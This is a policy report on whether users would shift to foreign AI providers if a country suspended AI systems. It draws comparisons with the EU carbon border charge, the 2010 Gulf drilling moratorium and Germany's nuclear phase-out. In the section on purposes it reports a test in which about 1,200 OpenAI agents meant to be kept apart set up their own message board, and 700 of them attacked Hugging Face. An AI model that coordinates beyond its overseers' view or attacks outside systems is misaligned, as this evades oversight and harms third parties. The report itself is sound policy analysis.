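For years the EU gave factories facing foreign competition most of their carbon allowances for free, and allowances were cheap. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2026), says that factories are also hard to move and that many other factors affect where companies produce. Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it a long way can cost more than a producer would save by avoiding the carbon price.

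Some of these protections have weakened as carbon prices have risen. In *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing policies?*, Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) used satellite-based estimates of emissions from steel and cement plants in 140 countries. The average carbon price these plants faced rose from $1.40 a tonne in January 2015 to $10.90 in December 2021. Leakage through trade offset 13% of the domestic emissions cuts.

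An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. It estimates a median leakage rate of about 3%. The mean is 14% because the rate is much higher in some countries and industries. Small open economies and producers of basic metals are among the most exposed.

None of this shows what would happen if companies paid a high carbon price on all their emissions and had no protection at the border. Extrapolating from past prices is also hard, because Chen and colleagues found no clear tendency for higher prices to cause more leakage.

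Electricity may be a better guide to AI than steel, because customers can switch to another supplier of either electricity or AI over an existing connection. However, a foreign AI model is a less perfect substitute than a unit of electricity. Chen and colleagues cite a model predicting a 45% leakage rate for California's trading system, and another American study that puts leakage at 42%. Observed data from the north-eastern states' system also suggest that gas-fired plants in neighbouring states produced more, but the overall estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

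### How the EU's border charge works

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and since 1 January 2026 they have owed a charge on them. The calculation for a tonne of steel has four steps:

1. The importer establishes how much carbon the foreign mill emitted, using verified data or a default value.
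2. The importer subtracts an amount that matches the free allowances an EU mill would receive.
3. The importer multiplies the remainder by the certificate price, which follows the price of EU allowances.
4. The importer deducts any carbon price already paid abroad.

The certificate price for the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36 a tonne, according to Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026). The example below assumes that the mill emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and paid no carbon price at home. It also assumes a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, the emissions level on which the EU bases free allowances. In 2026 EU mills receive free allowances for 97.5% of the benchmark, but the charge will phase in by 2034 as these allowances disappear, according to the European Parliament's *Carbon leakage*.

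| One tonne of imported steel | 2026 | 2034, at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emitted | 2.000 tonnes | 2.000 tonnes |
| Free-allowance adjustment | 1.365 tonnes | 0 |
| Carbon the importer pays for | 0.635 tonnes | 2.000 tonnes |
| Charge | €47.85 | €150.72 |

An EU mill with the same emissions would also have to buy allowances for 0.635 tonnes in 2026, so the two would face roughly equal costs. If the foreign mill had already paid €10 in carbon charges on that tonne of steel, the importer would owe €37.85.

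Importers haven't had to pay yet, because the EU won't start selling certificates until February 2027. They must hand over the certificates for 2026 by 30 September 2027. The penalty for missing certificates is €100 per tonne of carbon, according to Mondaq's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*.

The predictions in the earlier table compare a border adjustment with no protection. The EU is instead replacing an existing protection, free allowances, with a border charge, so leakage may not fall by the predicted 6 points. The EU's charge also gives exporters no refund for their carbon costs, which leaves them at a disadvantage in other countries. A rule that barred foreign AI services at home would likewise not help domestic providers compete abroad.

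### First results and trading partners' responses

Importers seem to have rushed iron and steel into the EU before its carbon border charge took effect. Silva (2026), in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, reports figures from Alwyn Hopkins of the accounting firm EY. EU imports of iron and steel were 65% above the usual December level in December 2025, then 27% below the usual January level a month later. If normal imports are similar in the two months, the total was still about 19% above normal, so the figures show a change in timing but no overall fall. Hopkins cautions that other steel tariffs may have contributed. Users could similarly download foreign open-weight models before an AI border measure took effect.

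Importers can avoid the EU's carbon charge on foreign steel by buying finished products made from it. To close this gap, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to add 417 such products from 2028, according to Silva's *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (2026). This would raise the annual value of covered imports from about €111 billion to €265 billion. The EU chose the products based on how much carbon adds to their cost, imports' share of the market, and how much carbon their production emits.

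India and South Africa have repeatedly objected to the EU imposing its carbon price on their exports. The dispute resurfaced at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Model results partly support the two countries' complaint. In the comparison by Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, countries with the climate policy lose three times as much income as the others before border adjustment and about the same amount after it.

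The paperwork is also a burden. Wu (2026) reports in *'It's absurd'* that small Chinese steel producers with cleaner technology are often among the hardest hit. A charge meant to favour clean producers can therefore hurt those that struggle to document their emissions.

The United Kingdom has responded with its own border charge, which starts on 1 January 2027. It has proposed exempting goods from the EU, according to Silva's *UK proposes CBAM exemption for EU, EEA, Swiss steel* (2026). The UK also wants to link its trading system to the EU's so that each side can exempt the other's goods, but that could take a long time. Switzerland began similar talks with the EU in 2010, and the agreement took effect in 2020.

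### How far the comparison applies to AI

Leakage rates under a carbon price and a suspension order are hard to compare because a carbon price lets a factory keep selling, whereas a suspension order stops a provider from selling covered systems altogether. Suppose a carbon price cuts a steel industry's emissions by 100 tonnes, with an invented split of 80 from cleaner furnaces and 20 from lost sales. If emissions abroad rise by 13 tonnes, the leakage rate is 13%. But if foreign mills are equally clean, they have replaced 65% of the lost sales. A low carbon leakage rate can therefore hide a large shift to foreign suppliers among the customers who leave. Under a suspension, all of the reduction comes from lost sales.

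Free allowances have no good equivalent for AI suspensions either. They help a factory keep its customers by reducing its costs. Compensation could keep a suspended AI company in business, but the company still couldn't serve its customers.

AI use can also move much faster than steel production, because a steelworks takes years to build, whereas a developer can change models in minutes and even a large regulated business can do so within months. AI has almost no transport costs, and customers don't have to build anything abroad. Leakage from a wide suspension would therefore probably be well above the 13% or 14% found for industry, although the carbon studies can't show by how much.

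Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a factory emits it, so a 14% leakage rate means that a policy loses 14% of its climate benefit. An AI leakage rate doesn't show how much of a suspension's benefit is lost, because some models are more dangerous than others.

Officials can estimate a steelworks' emissions from its fuel, electricity and output, and can check some of them by satellite. An AI provider may not disclose which model its service uses, and it can change the model overnight or send different requests to different models. Testers can still measure what the service can do, but their results may not apply after the next change.

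### What an AI border measure would need

The EU collects its carbon charge from importers, who are in its territory, rather than from foreign producers. The closest equivalents to these importers for AI are businesses that buy foreign services and cloud companies that host foreign models. A free chatbot or a privately downloaded model has no importer.

Small users are also a bigger problem for AI than small importers are for carbon border charges. The EU's charge exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year of most covered goods, because these importers account for very little carbon. But a criminal could do serious harm with a few dollars' worth of a dangerous model, so restrictions on foreign AI with a similar exemption would limit the shift of ordinary business to foreign providers without stopping the most dangerous use.

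During a suspension, the government would need to ban foreign systems with the suspended capability, because a charge would let anyone who paid keep using them. A charge would make more sense after the suspension, if domestic companies had to pay for new tests and safeguards before offering their systems again.

| | EU carbon charge | AI ban during a suspension | AI charge after a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
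| What officials measure | Carbon emitted in production | Whether the system has the suspended capability | Tokens sold and spending on required safeguards |
| If the supplier gives no data | Default value for emissions | Treat the system as covered | Charge the full domestic safety cost |
| What reduces the burden | Carbon price paid abroad | Tests showing the capability is absent | Equivalent safeguards already in place |
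| What the buyer must do | Buy certificates | Stop using the system | Pay the difference |

Suppose domestic providers spend $60 million a year on the new safeguards and sell 20 trillion tokens, a cost of $3 per million tokens. A foreign provider has spent the equivalent of $1 per million on similar safeguards and sells 5 trillion tokens in the country. Its customers would owe a border charge of $2 per million tokens, or $10 million in total. The charge would remove the provider's cost advantage but wouldn't make its model safer, so a government that cared mainly about safety would do better to require the safeguards directly.

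Treating undisclosed systems as covered would give foreign providers a reason to cooperate, but it could shut out small companies with harmless models, much as the EU's paperwork hurts cleaner steelmakers. The rule would also have to cover, from the start, products built on foreign models, to avoid the gap that the EU is now closing for goods made of steel.

A government could exempt providers from countries that had suspended the same class of systems, as the UK proposes to exempt EU goods from its carbon charge. This would give other governments a reason to join. But the governments would need to agree in advance on which systems to suspend and how to test them, since an emergency would leave no time for negotiations like those between Switzerland and the EU.

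## The 2010 US drilling moratorium and Germany's nuclear exit

In 2010 the United States ordered companies to stop drilling for oil in deep water, and in 2011 Germany ordered its nuclear power stations to close. Both governments acted for safety after a disaster. Their orders were stricter than a carbon price, which lets a factory keep running as long as it pays. Some of the drilling rigs left for Africa, South America and Vietnam, and Germany replaced part of its lost electricity with imports.

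### The order and the June ruling

On 20 April 2010, an explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well about 50 miles off Louisiana. The explosion began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in water more than 500 feet deep. The order stopped work on 33 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

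During the moratorium, companies could keep pumping oil from wells they had already finished. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), an assessment by several US agencies, cites a count of 591 such wells in deep water. In this respect the moratorium resembled a halt to training AI models that leaves existing models on sale, since buyers would feel the effect only later. The agencies expected the moratorium to delay production of about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, or 0.09% of world demand. They expected no noticeable effect on the oil price because other producers had plenty of spare capacity.

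Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order on 22 June, objecting both to its breadth and to how the Interior Department had presented its evidence. His ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), recounts that the department's safety report implied that outside engineers had endorsed its recommendations. Eight of them said publicly that they did not support a blanket six-month halt. The draft they had reviewed proposed stopping only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, and the department widened the halt after their final review.

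Feldman also noted that most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. He saw no sign that the department had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules. He listed the movement of rigs "to other sites around the world" among the harms that justified blocking the order.

Little or no drilling resumed after his ruling. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling because the government had not shown that companies were likely to resume drilling. The companies probably saw little point in starting an expensive well that a new order could stop halfway. An AI company that won a similar case might find its customers just as reluctant to rebuild their products on a model that the government was still trying to suspend.

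Salazar issued a new order on 12 July that defined the covered rigs by their blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, instead of by water depth. It was due to expire on 30 November, but he could end it sooner if the industry had made drilling safer, found ways to contain a runaway well and freed enough equipment to fight a second spill. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early.

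### Where the rigs went

Some observers predicted an exodus of rigs from the Gulf. Eric Smith of the Tulane Energy Institute told Offshore Engineer (*Deepwater drilling moratorium delivers a potentially lethal punch*) that if the rigs left, deepwater drilling there would be crippled for "the next five or six years", whenever the order expired. Two industry analysts expected only a quarter to a third of the rigs to leave, and many of those to return or be replaced (Beaubouef 2010, *Gulf of Mexico*).

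The analysts were closer. Sean Shafer of the consultancy Quest Offshore Resources told Congress in October 2011 that 11 of the 33 floating rigs operating before the moratorium had left. Seven went to Africa, three to South America and one to Vietnam. Only one had come back, according to his testimony in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *One Year After President Obama's Gulf of Mexico 6-Month Moratorium Officially Lifted* (2012).

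Reuters' *FACTBOX-Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (June 2011) lists eight departures, some of which were still planned at the time.

| Rig | Announced | Destination | Return or length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean Endeavor | 9 July 2010 | Egypt | – |
| Ocean Confidence | 12 July 2010 | Republic of Congo, then Angola | Due back in October 2011 |
| Marianas | 1 September 2010 | West Africa | – |
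| Discoverer Americas | 14 September 2010 | Egypt | Returned in March 2011 |
| Ensco 8503 | 1 December 2010 | French Guiana | Contract to August 2011 |
| Clyde Boudreaux | 27 January 2011 | Brazil | One year |
| Deep Ocean Ascension | Due to leave by mid-2011 | Mediterranean | – |
| Ocean Monarch | 14 June 2011 | Vietnam | Three months from November 2011 |

Four of the eight announcements came before Salazar lifted the moratorium, including one on 9 July, after a court had blocked his first order and before he issued his second. The other four rigs left, or planned to leave, after he lifted the moratorium, while companies were still waiting for permits. The uncertain restart therefore seems to have driven away about as many rigs as the moratorium.

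Dividing the number of rigs that moved abroad by the fall in the number working in the Gulf gives a rough leakage rate for drilling. When the order ended, about 26 fewer rigs were working than before the spill, and about five had left, a rate of 19%. By September 2011 the shortfall had shrunk to 12, but 10 rigs were abroad, so the rate had risen to 83%. The calculation combines counts from different sources and assumes that each rig that left added to drilling abroad and would otherwise have stayed in the Gulf. The rate rose mainly because rigs that had waited in the Gulf went back to work while most of those abroad stayed there. A government that measured AI leakage after a suspension could see a similar rise even while its own industry was recovering.

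### Why most rigs stayed

Oil companies usually rent rigs on long contracts, and most had to keep paying rent during the moratorium. The interagency report estimated that an affected rig cost about $644,000 a day to operate on average, roughly half of it rent. An owner could therefore collect about $320,000 a day for an idle rig. Noble, which owned six deepwater rigs in the Gulf, agreed to take a reduced rate from Shell and keep its rigs ready to start as soon as the ban ended. According to Beaubouef, this saved Noble from having to find other customers when oil companies had few promising reservoirs elsewhere ready to drill.

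Rig owners also kept most of their crews, because skilled workers would be expensive to replace. Many did maintenance they would otherwise have done later. They were waiting because they expected the moratorium to end within six months, and they told federal officials that they could not keep waiting through a longer one.

The same contracts gave some oil companies a reason to move a rig. Norway's Statoil was paying $482,000 a day for the Discoverer Americas. Daily News Egypt's *Transocean rig leaving Gulf of Mexico for Egypt* reports that Statoil agreed to pay $4,000 a day more to use it in Egypt for five months. Leaving the rig idle for those five months would have cost about $72 million in rent. Using it in Egypt cost about $600,000 more, plus the expense of the move, but Statoil was able to drill. Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean moves deepwater rigs from Gulf of Mexico* reports that Italy's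 Eni, which had rented the Marianas for $565,000 a day in the Gulf, kept it working in Nigeria.

Statoil's rig also returned to the Gulf, because its contract ran until November 2013 and required it to return in March 2011. The Clyde Boudreaux went to Brazil for a year at a reduced rate of $290,000 a day, and its owner expected more rigs to follow.

An AI laboratory with long contracts for American computing power would likewise have to keep paying during a suspension of training, which would discourage it from renting more abroad. A laboratory that already had data centres in several countries could shift its training between them, as Statoil and Eni did with their rigs, unless the order covered its foreign operations. But the speed at which rigs moved is a poor guide to how quickly customers would switch to a foreign model, because customers have no equipment to move.

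### The wait for permits

The moratorium lasted 137 days from the first order. After Salazar lifted it, the industry waited another 139 days for the first new permit. *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo* (Greenberg, 2012) gives the number of deepwater rigs at work.

| Date | Deepwater rigs working |
|---|---|
| Before the spill | About 33 |
| 12 October 2010, when the moratorium ended | 7 |
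| End of February 2011, when permits resumed | 10 |
| End of July 2011 | 18 |
| Beginning of February 2012 | 24 |

Critics blamed the government for the delay in issuing permits. *The BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2011), from the Republican-led House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, calls the delay a "permitorium" and says permits had usually taken two weeks before the spill. It credits the eventual permits to a federal judge, who set deadlines in March for decisions on seven applications.

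Greenberg describes a more practical obstacle. The new rules required companies to show they could quickly contain a runaway underwater well, and no suitable system existed. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell set up a joint company to provide one, and the firm Helix developed another. Regulators also returned early applications several times because they were incomplete. Even Shell, which learned the new requirements quickly, needed about 200 days to get from an exploration plan to a drilling permit, compared with 50 before. The timing of the first permits fits both explanations.

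An AI suspension could continue in practice in the same way if the government lifted it but required a safeguard that nobody had built. Customers would decide whether to wait based on when they could use the service again, regardless of when the order formally ended. Suspended laboratories might shorten the delay by developing a safeguard or a set of tests together, as with the joint containment system. They could then return at about the same time, and none would lose customers to a domestic rival that had finished first. They might need protection from competition law to work together.

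Drilling recovered much faster than Smith had predicted. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that it returned to its pre-spill level in 2012 (UPI, 2013). By April 2013, oil companies had 37 floating rigs under contract in the deepwater Gulf. Many of the additional rigs were newly built, including eight that arrived in 2012 alone, according to *Gulf drilling rebounds to pre-Macondo levels* (Beaubouef, 2013). High oil prices and large new discoveries drew replacement rigs to the Gulf.

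An industry can return to its old level without recovering all the growth it lost. Shafer said companies had planned to have 44 floating rigs operating by mid-2012, but he then expected 35. The permit figures also make the recovery look more complete than it was. The government approved 61 new deepwater wells in the year to February 2012, only six fewer than in the year to February 2010, but the recession had made that earlier year a poor one (Drilling Contractor, 2012). A suspended AI industry could likewise regain its old number of customers within a year and still have a smaller share of the market if the market had doubled.

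### Forecast and measured job losses

The interagency report appeared in September 2010, while the moratorium was still in force. It compared its forecast of temporary job losses with earlier forecasts.

| Forecast by | Area | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana State University (Dismukes) | Louisiana | 10,000–16,000 |
| Louisiana State University (Richardson) | Louisiana | 17,000 |
| Louisiana Department of Economic Development | Louisiana | 10,000–20,000 |
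| Minerals Management Service | Gulf Coast | 23,000 |
| Louisiana State University (Dismukes) | Gulf Coast | 35,000 |
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | Gulf Coast | 30,000–46,000 |
| Interagency report | Gulf Coast | 8,000–12,000 |

By September it was clear that rig owners had not dismissed virtually everyone, although almost all the earlier studies had assumed they would. Of about 9,700 people who worked on deepwater rigs in April, the agencies expected an average of only 2,000 to lose their jobs or leave the region during the six months.

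The rest of their estimate came from lost spending. They calculated that oil companies would spend $1.81 billion less in the region, and assumed that every $92,136 of spending normally supports one job. They then counted only 40% to 60% of the result, because the halt was temporary and BP was spending heavily on the clean-up:

jobs lost = ($1.81 billion ÷ $92,136) × 0.4 to 0.6 = about 7,900 to 11,800

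Without that reduction, the estimate would have been about 19,700, much closer to the Minerals Management Service's 23,000. The agencies acknowledged they did not know how large the reduction should be, so their low figure depends partly on the judgement of a government defending its own order.

Early employment data gave some support to the lower forecast. In the five Louisiana parishes (counties) most dependent on offshore drilling, employment rose by 0.7% between April and July, the same as in the whole state. By mid-September, only 820 of the more than 300,000 people claiming unemployment benefits in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas had given the moratorium as the reason, though self-employed people could not claim these benefits. BP said it had spent more than $8 billion on the clean-up in the moratorium's first three months, while spending on deepwater drilling had fallen by about $1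 billion. The employment figures therefore can't show how many jobs the moratorium would have eliminated without the clean-up.

The forecast covered only the six months to the end of November 2010, so it left out most of the 139-day wait for permits. Shafer estimated that losing the 11 rigs meant 11,500 fewer jobs a year for two years. At the agencies' average of 233 workers a rig, those rigs would have employed only about 2,600 people on board, so most of the jobs in his estimate must have been elsewhere in the industry. His firm advised oil companies, and nobody seems to have checked his estimate against later payrolls.

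Small suppliers had less money than the big rig owners to outlast the moratorium. One business owner with 35 years in the industry told the House Oversight Committee's staff that he would never again expose himself and his employees to the risk of doing business in the United States. Startups that sell products built on a suspended AI model would be in a similar position. They might fail or switch to a foreign model while the suspended model's developer could still afford to wait.

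Forecasts of AI leakage could repeat both errors in these job forecasts. Opponents of a suspension may assume everyone will switch to foreign providers at once, as the early studies assumed every rig worker would lose his job. Supporters may count only the losses expected during the order, as the interagency report did, and overlook those from a slow restart.

### What replaced Germany's nuclear power

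After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany immediately closed almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Fuel prices, demand, and wind and solar output were also changing, so comparing Germany's electricity trade before and after the closures would not isolate their effect.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate the effect of the closures alone. They found that Germany replaced the lost nuclear power mainly by burning more coal and increasing its net electricity imports.

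The estimated cost changed between versions of the study.

| Version | Cost to society per year | Part due to deaths from air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2019 | About $12 billion | Over 70% |
| Journal article, 2022 | €3 billion to €8 billion | More than half |

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the working paper's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. Seventy per cent of $12 billion is $8.4 billion, so the working paper valued each death at roughly $7.6 million or more. A lower value per death would reduce the estimated cost but not the number of deaths. The journal article's range is the better guide to the cost because it is the later, published result. Even its upper end is below $12 billion after conversion.

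Both versions compare these costs with the benefits of closing the plants. In the 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues concluded that even the largest estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far below $12 billion a year. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) say policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. Someone who cares more about avoiding a rare catastrophe than about the average number of deaths could still disagree. The same disagreement would arise over an AI suspension that caused small but certain losses to prevent an unlikely disaster.

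### Domestic coal and foreign electricity

Most of the harm the study measured came from air pollution, much of it from German coal plants. Switching to domestic coal is substitution rather than leakage, but Germany's experience shows that a domestic substitute can also be dangerous. Similarly, if a government suspended the best AI models, a hospital might fall back on an older domestic model that made more mistakes reading scans. Some patients could be worse off even though none of the hospital's AI use had moved abroad.

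Domestic substitution can also make the leakage rate hard to interpret. Suppose a country closes reactors that produced 100 units of electricity. Its coal plants produce 60 more, net imports rise by 30, and consumption falls by 10. Domestic supply has fallen by 40, so the leakage rate is 30/40, or 75%, although imports replaced 30% of the nuclear power.

Net imports can rise even if a country buys nothing more from abroad. If it used to export 30 units of electricity and now keeps them for its own customers, its neighbours have to generate that electricity themselves. Foreign customers of a suspended American AI model would be in much the same position.

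Electricity generation can also shift abroad faster than drilling. If power lines already connect the countries, a foreign plant with spare capacity can run for more hours without waiting for new construction or equipment. A foreign AI provider with idle chips could take on customers as quickly.

### Risk from a neighbour's reactors

When a country closes its own reactors, it removes the risk of an accident at those plants but not at plants across the border. How imported electricity affects safety depends on which foreign plants supply it and whether they would have run anyway. If a reactor near the border would run at full power all year in any case, selling more of its output to the country adds almost nothing to the existing risk to border towns. The risk increases if the extra demand persuades the neighbour to run the reactor more or keep it open for another ten years.

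A foreign AI model already on sale before a suspension is in some ways like that reactor. A criminal who could already use it gains nothing when ordinary businesses sign up. But the businesses' payments could help the provider train a more capable model, just as export income could keep an old reactor open.

Distance offers much less protection against AI than against an oil spill or a nuclear accident. Once the Discoverer Americas moved to Egypt, it could no longer cause a blowout off Louisiana's coast, but an AI model running in another country can still help someone attack a hospital in New Orleans.

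## Whether leakage defeats the safety purpose

An industry-wide suspension could reduce harm even if most users moved to foreign providers, provided that the foreign systems were less dangerous than the suspended ones. The three views ultimately disagree about whether they would be. People who think the order works expect most of the danger to end with the suspended systems. Opponents expect it to move abroad with the users, and supporters of border measures expect the same unless the government blocks access to foreign providers.

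### The break-even leakage rate

Suppose each unit of suspended domestic use would have caused a certain average harm, and each unit of the foreign use that replaces it causes a different amount. Then:

harm avoided = fall in domestic use × (domestic harm per unit − leakage rate × foreign harm per unit)

The order reduces harm as long as the leakage rate stays below a break-even level:

break-even leakage rate = domestic harm per unit ÷ foreign harm per unit

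In the opening example, 100 units of domestic use stop and foreign use rises by 70. The table adds invented amounts of harm.

| Invented figures | Safer foreign model | More dangerous foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic harm per unit | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Foreign harm per unit | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Break-even leakage rate | 200% | 50% |
| Harm avoided at home | $1 million | $1 million |
| Harm added by 70 foreign units | $350,000 | $1.4 million |
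| Overall effect of the order | $650,000 less harm | $400,000 more harm |

If the foreign model is more dangerous than the suspended one, whether the order reduces harm depends on border measures. In the earlier example, barring only foreign services left leakage at 55%, so the order would still add $100,000 of harm. Barring cloud hosting as well cut leakage to 25%, and the order would then prevent $500,000 of harm. If half of the home users got around the block on services, leakage fell only to 39%, and the order would prevent $220,000 of harm.

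The average leakage rate can mislead, because a few users may cause nearly all the harm. Suppose criminals account for 2 of the 100 units and for all of the damage. If both units move abroad along with 68 units of ordinary work, the leakage rate is 70%, but all of the criminal use continues. If the foreign model serves criminals equally well, the order has prevented no damage. Criminals are also more likely than banks to get round a block. A government would therefore want to know the leakage rate among dangerous users, which nobody has measured.

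The formula also leaves out the benefits of the suspended use and any harm from domestic substitutes, such as the coal plants that replaced Germany's reactors, so an order can pass the break-even test and still do more harm than good.

### How the purpose changes the answer

The break-even rate depends on the danger that led to the suspension. The ratios below are invented, but their ranking reflects how much of each danger would probably move with users to foreign providers.

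| Danger | Foreign harm per unit, if domestic harm is 1 | Break-even leakage rate | Change in harm at 70% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one model family | 0.1 | 1,000% | −93% |
| Misaligned system in many firms | 0.2 | 500% | −86% |
| Misuse, with weaker foreign models | 0.5 | 200% | −65% |
| Misuse, with equal foreign models | 1 | 100% | −30%, or none if every criminal moves |
| Society's dependence on AI | 1.5 | 67% | +5% |

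A company that stops using a flawed model family escapes that flaw, although its new model may have others. Switching to a domestic rival's model would work just as well, so such a flaw justifies suspending one developer's models but gives little reason to suspend the whole industry's. The government also has to establish that other models don't share the problem. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do what Fable did in June 2026, the danger was misuse of a widely available capability, and suspending Fable did little to reduce it.

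A misaligned system pursues goals its developer did not intend. If thousands of firms run copies of one, the copies might act together, and each firm that replaces its copy with an unrelated foreign model reduces that danger. Perez recounts that in an internal OpenAI test in July, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart set up their own message board. Seven hundred of them then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. During those days no government could have known which company to name in an order. An industry-wide suspension would have covered OpenAI, but only if it included internal use, because the agents were not on sale.

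Leakage would hardly matter in a four-day suspension. In a longer one, firms might rush to install foreign models and test them less than they tested the old ones. Those models could be misaligned too, given the limits on Chinese safety training that Hajdari describes.

Misuse is much more likely to continue after a suspension order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, points out that anyone can train the safeguards out of a model whose weights are public. Closed models do not fully prevent misuse either, since the hacking group GTG-1002 used ordinary commercial accounts. A state that loses access to the best models can therefore be "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence".

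An order can still delay misuse while foreign models are weaker. British testers estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so suspending a model as soon as it shows a new hacking ability might keep that ability from most criminals for about half a year. Defenders could use the time to repair vulnerable software, preferably with an exemption that let them keep using the suspended model. The delay ends when foreign models catch up, and the order then restrains only the people who obey it.

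Leakage most undermines a suspension when the government's aim is to make society less dependent on AI. A hospital that can't run its wards without an AI system is no less dependent after it switches to a foreign one. In the 100-unit example, only the 30 units that stop reduce dependence. The 70 that move may make it worse, because the government can't order a foreign supplier to keep serving the hospital. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that countries without their own frontier models may have to accept political conditions for continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. An American hospital that relied on a Chinese service would give Beijing similar leverage. Requiring hospitals to practise working without AI would probably reduce dependence more than a suspension that sent them to another supplier.

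### Whether a pause in training would be undone

A government that wants to slow frontier training needs a different measure of success, because the danger lies in models that nobody has built yet. Little use shifts to foreign providers at first, but the suspension delays those models less if foreign laboratories continue training, or if domestic ones make up the lost time after they restart.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered new computing hardware would reduce the risk of catastrophe. But he thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have "more ambiguous impacts". Development would shift to countries with laxer rules, and chip production would continue, so laboratories would restart with more hardware and progress faster than before.

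One reader objected that Silicon Valley was already close to the laxest place on Earth for technology companies, and asked which other places were ready to take its talent and hardware. The reply is presumably Christiano's, since it explains what the post meant by "the West". He expected a US pause to slow AI development materially, but thought catch-up growth would eventually recover much of the delay. He left open whether "that bounce back is 10% or 50% or 90%". For a 12-month pause, those figures would leave a lasting delay of about 11 months, six months or five weeks.

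Christiano was ambivalent about such a pause, partly because he thought a one-year pause in 2023 would be worth much less than a later one. A pause in 2026 would be worth more by that reasoning, now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems.

Other commenters disputed the argument about hardware. One wrote that a pause would also slow chip production, because laboratories' spending drives it. The same commenter said the research group AI Impacts had found no historical parallel for a sudden jump caused by accumulated hardware. Another believed that politically realistic hardware controls could gain significant time. Chipmakers would probably keep filling existing orders during a pause of a few months, so the spending argument applies better to a pause long enough to change investment plans.

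American laboratories could recover quickly because they have far more computing power. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts them six to nine months ahead of Chinese laboratories, with about seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and considers it more important than a lead of a few months. He estimates a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

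If American laboratories stopped training for six months while Chinese ones continued at full speed, they would lose six months of ground. Working at 1.9 times the Chinese pace after restarting, they would regain 0.9 months of ground each month and recover all six in just under seven months. That would reassure someone who mainly fears falling behind China, but the faster American laboratories recover, the less the pause slows frontier AI.

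Parrack himself defends a milder measure than suspension, in which laboratories would continue to sell their models but do research below their maximum speed, for example under a cap on computing. He notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. Neither estimate covers the effect of a complete stop.

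Many people who favour slowing AI development want China to slow down too. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), argues that the United States must seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours a global halt but lists how international it must be, and how soon, as an open research question.

### How far Chinese laboratories depend on American ones

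Chinese laboratories might slow down if American ones stopped, because they may be learning from American models. If US research were 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the American lead should be growing steadily, yet it has averaged about seven months for years. Either the speed estimate is too high or Chinese laboratories learn enough from American models to keep up.

The blog post *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing public US models might slow both countries without a treaty. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of US models.

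America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady lag of Chinese models as a sign that their developers repeatedly copy American models through distillation and release the result a few months later. It says that without distillation, the US lead "might be far larger than seven months". Anthropic, which competes with these developers, has estimated that cutting off their access to both chips and distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months.

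Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively offers another explanation for the steady lag, which is that the gap in computing power has not changed much. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it.

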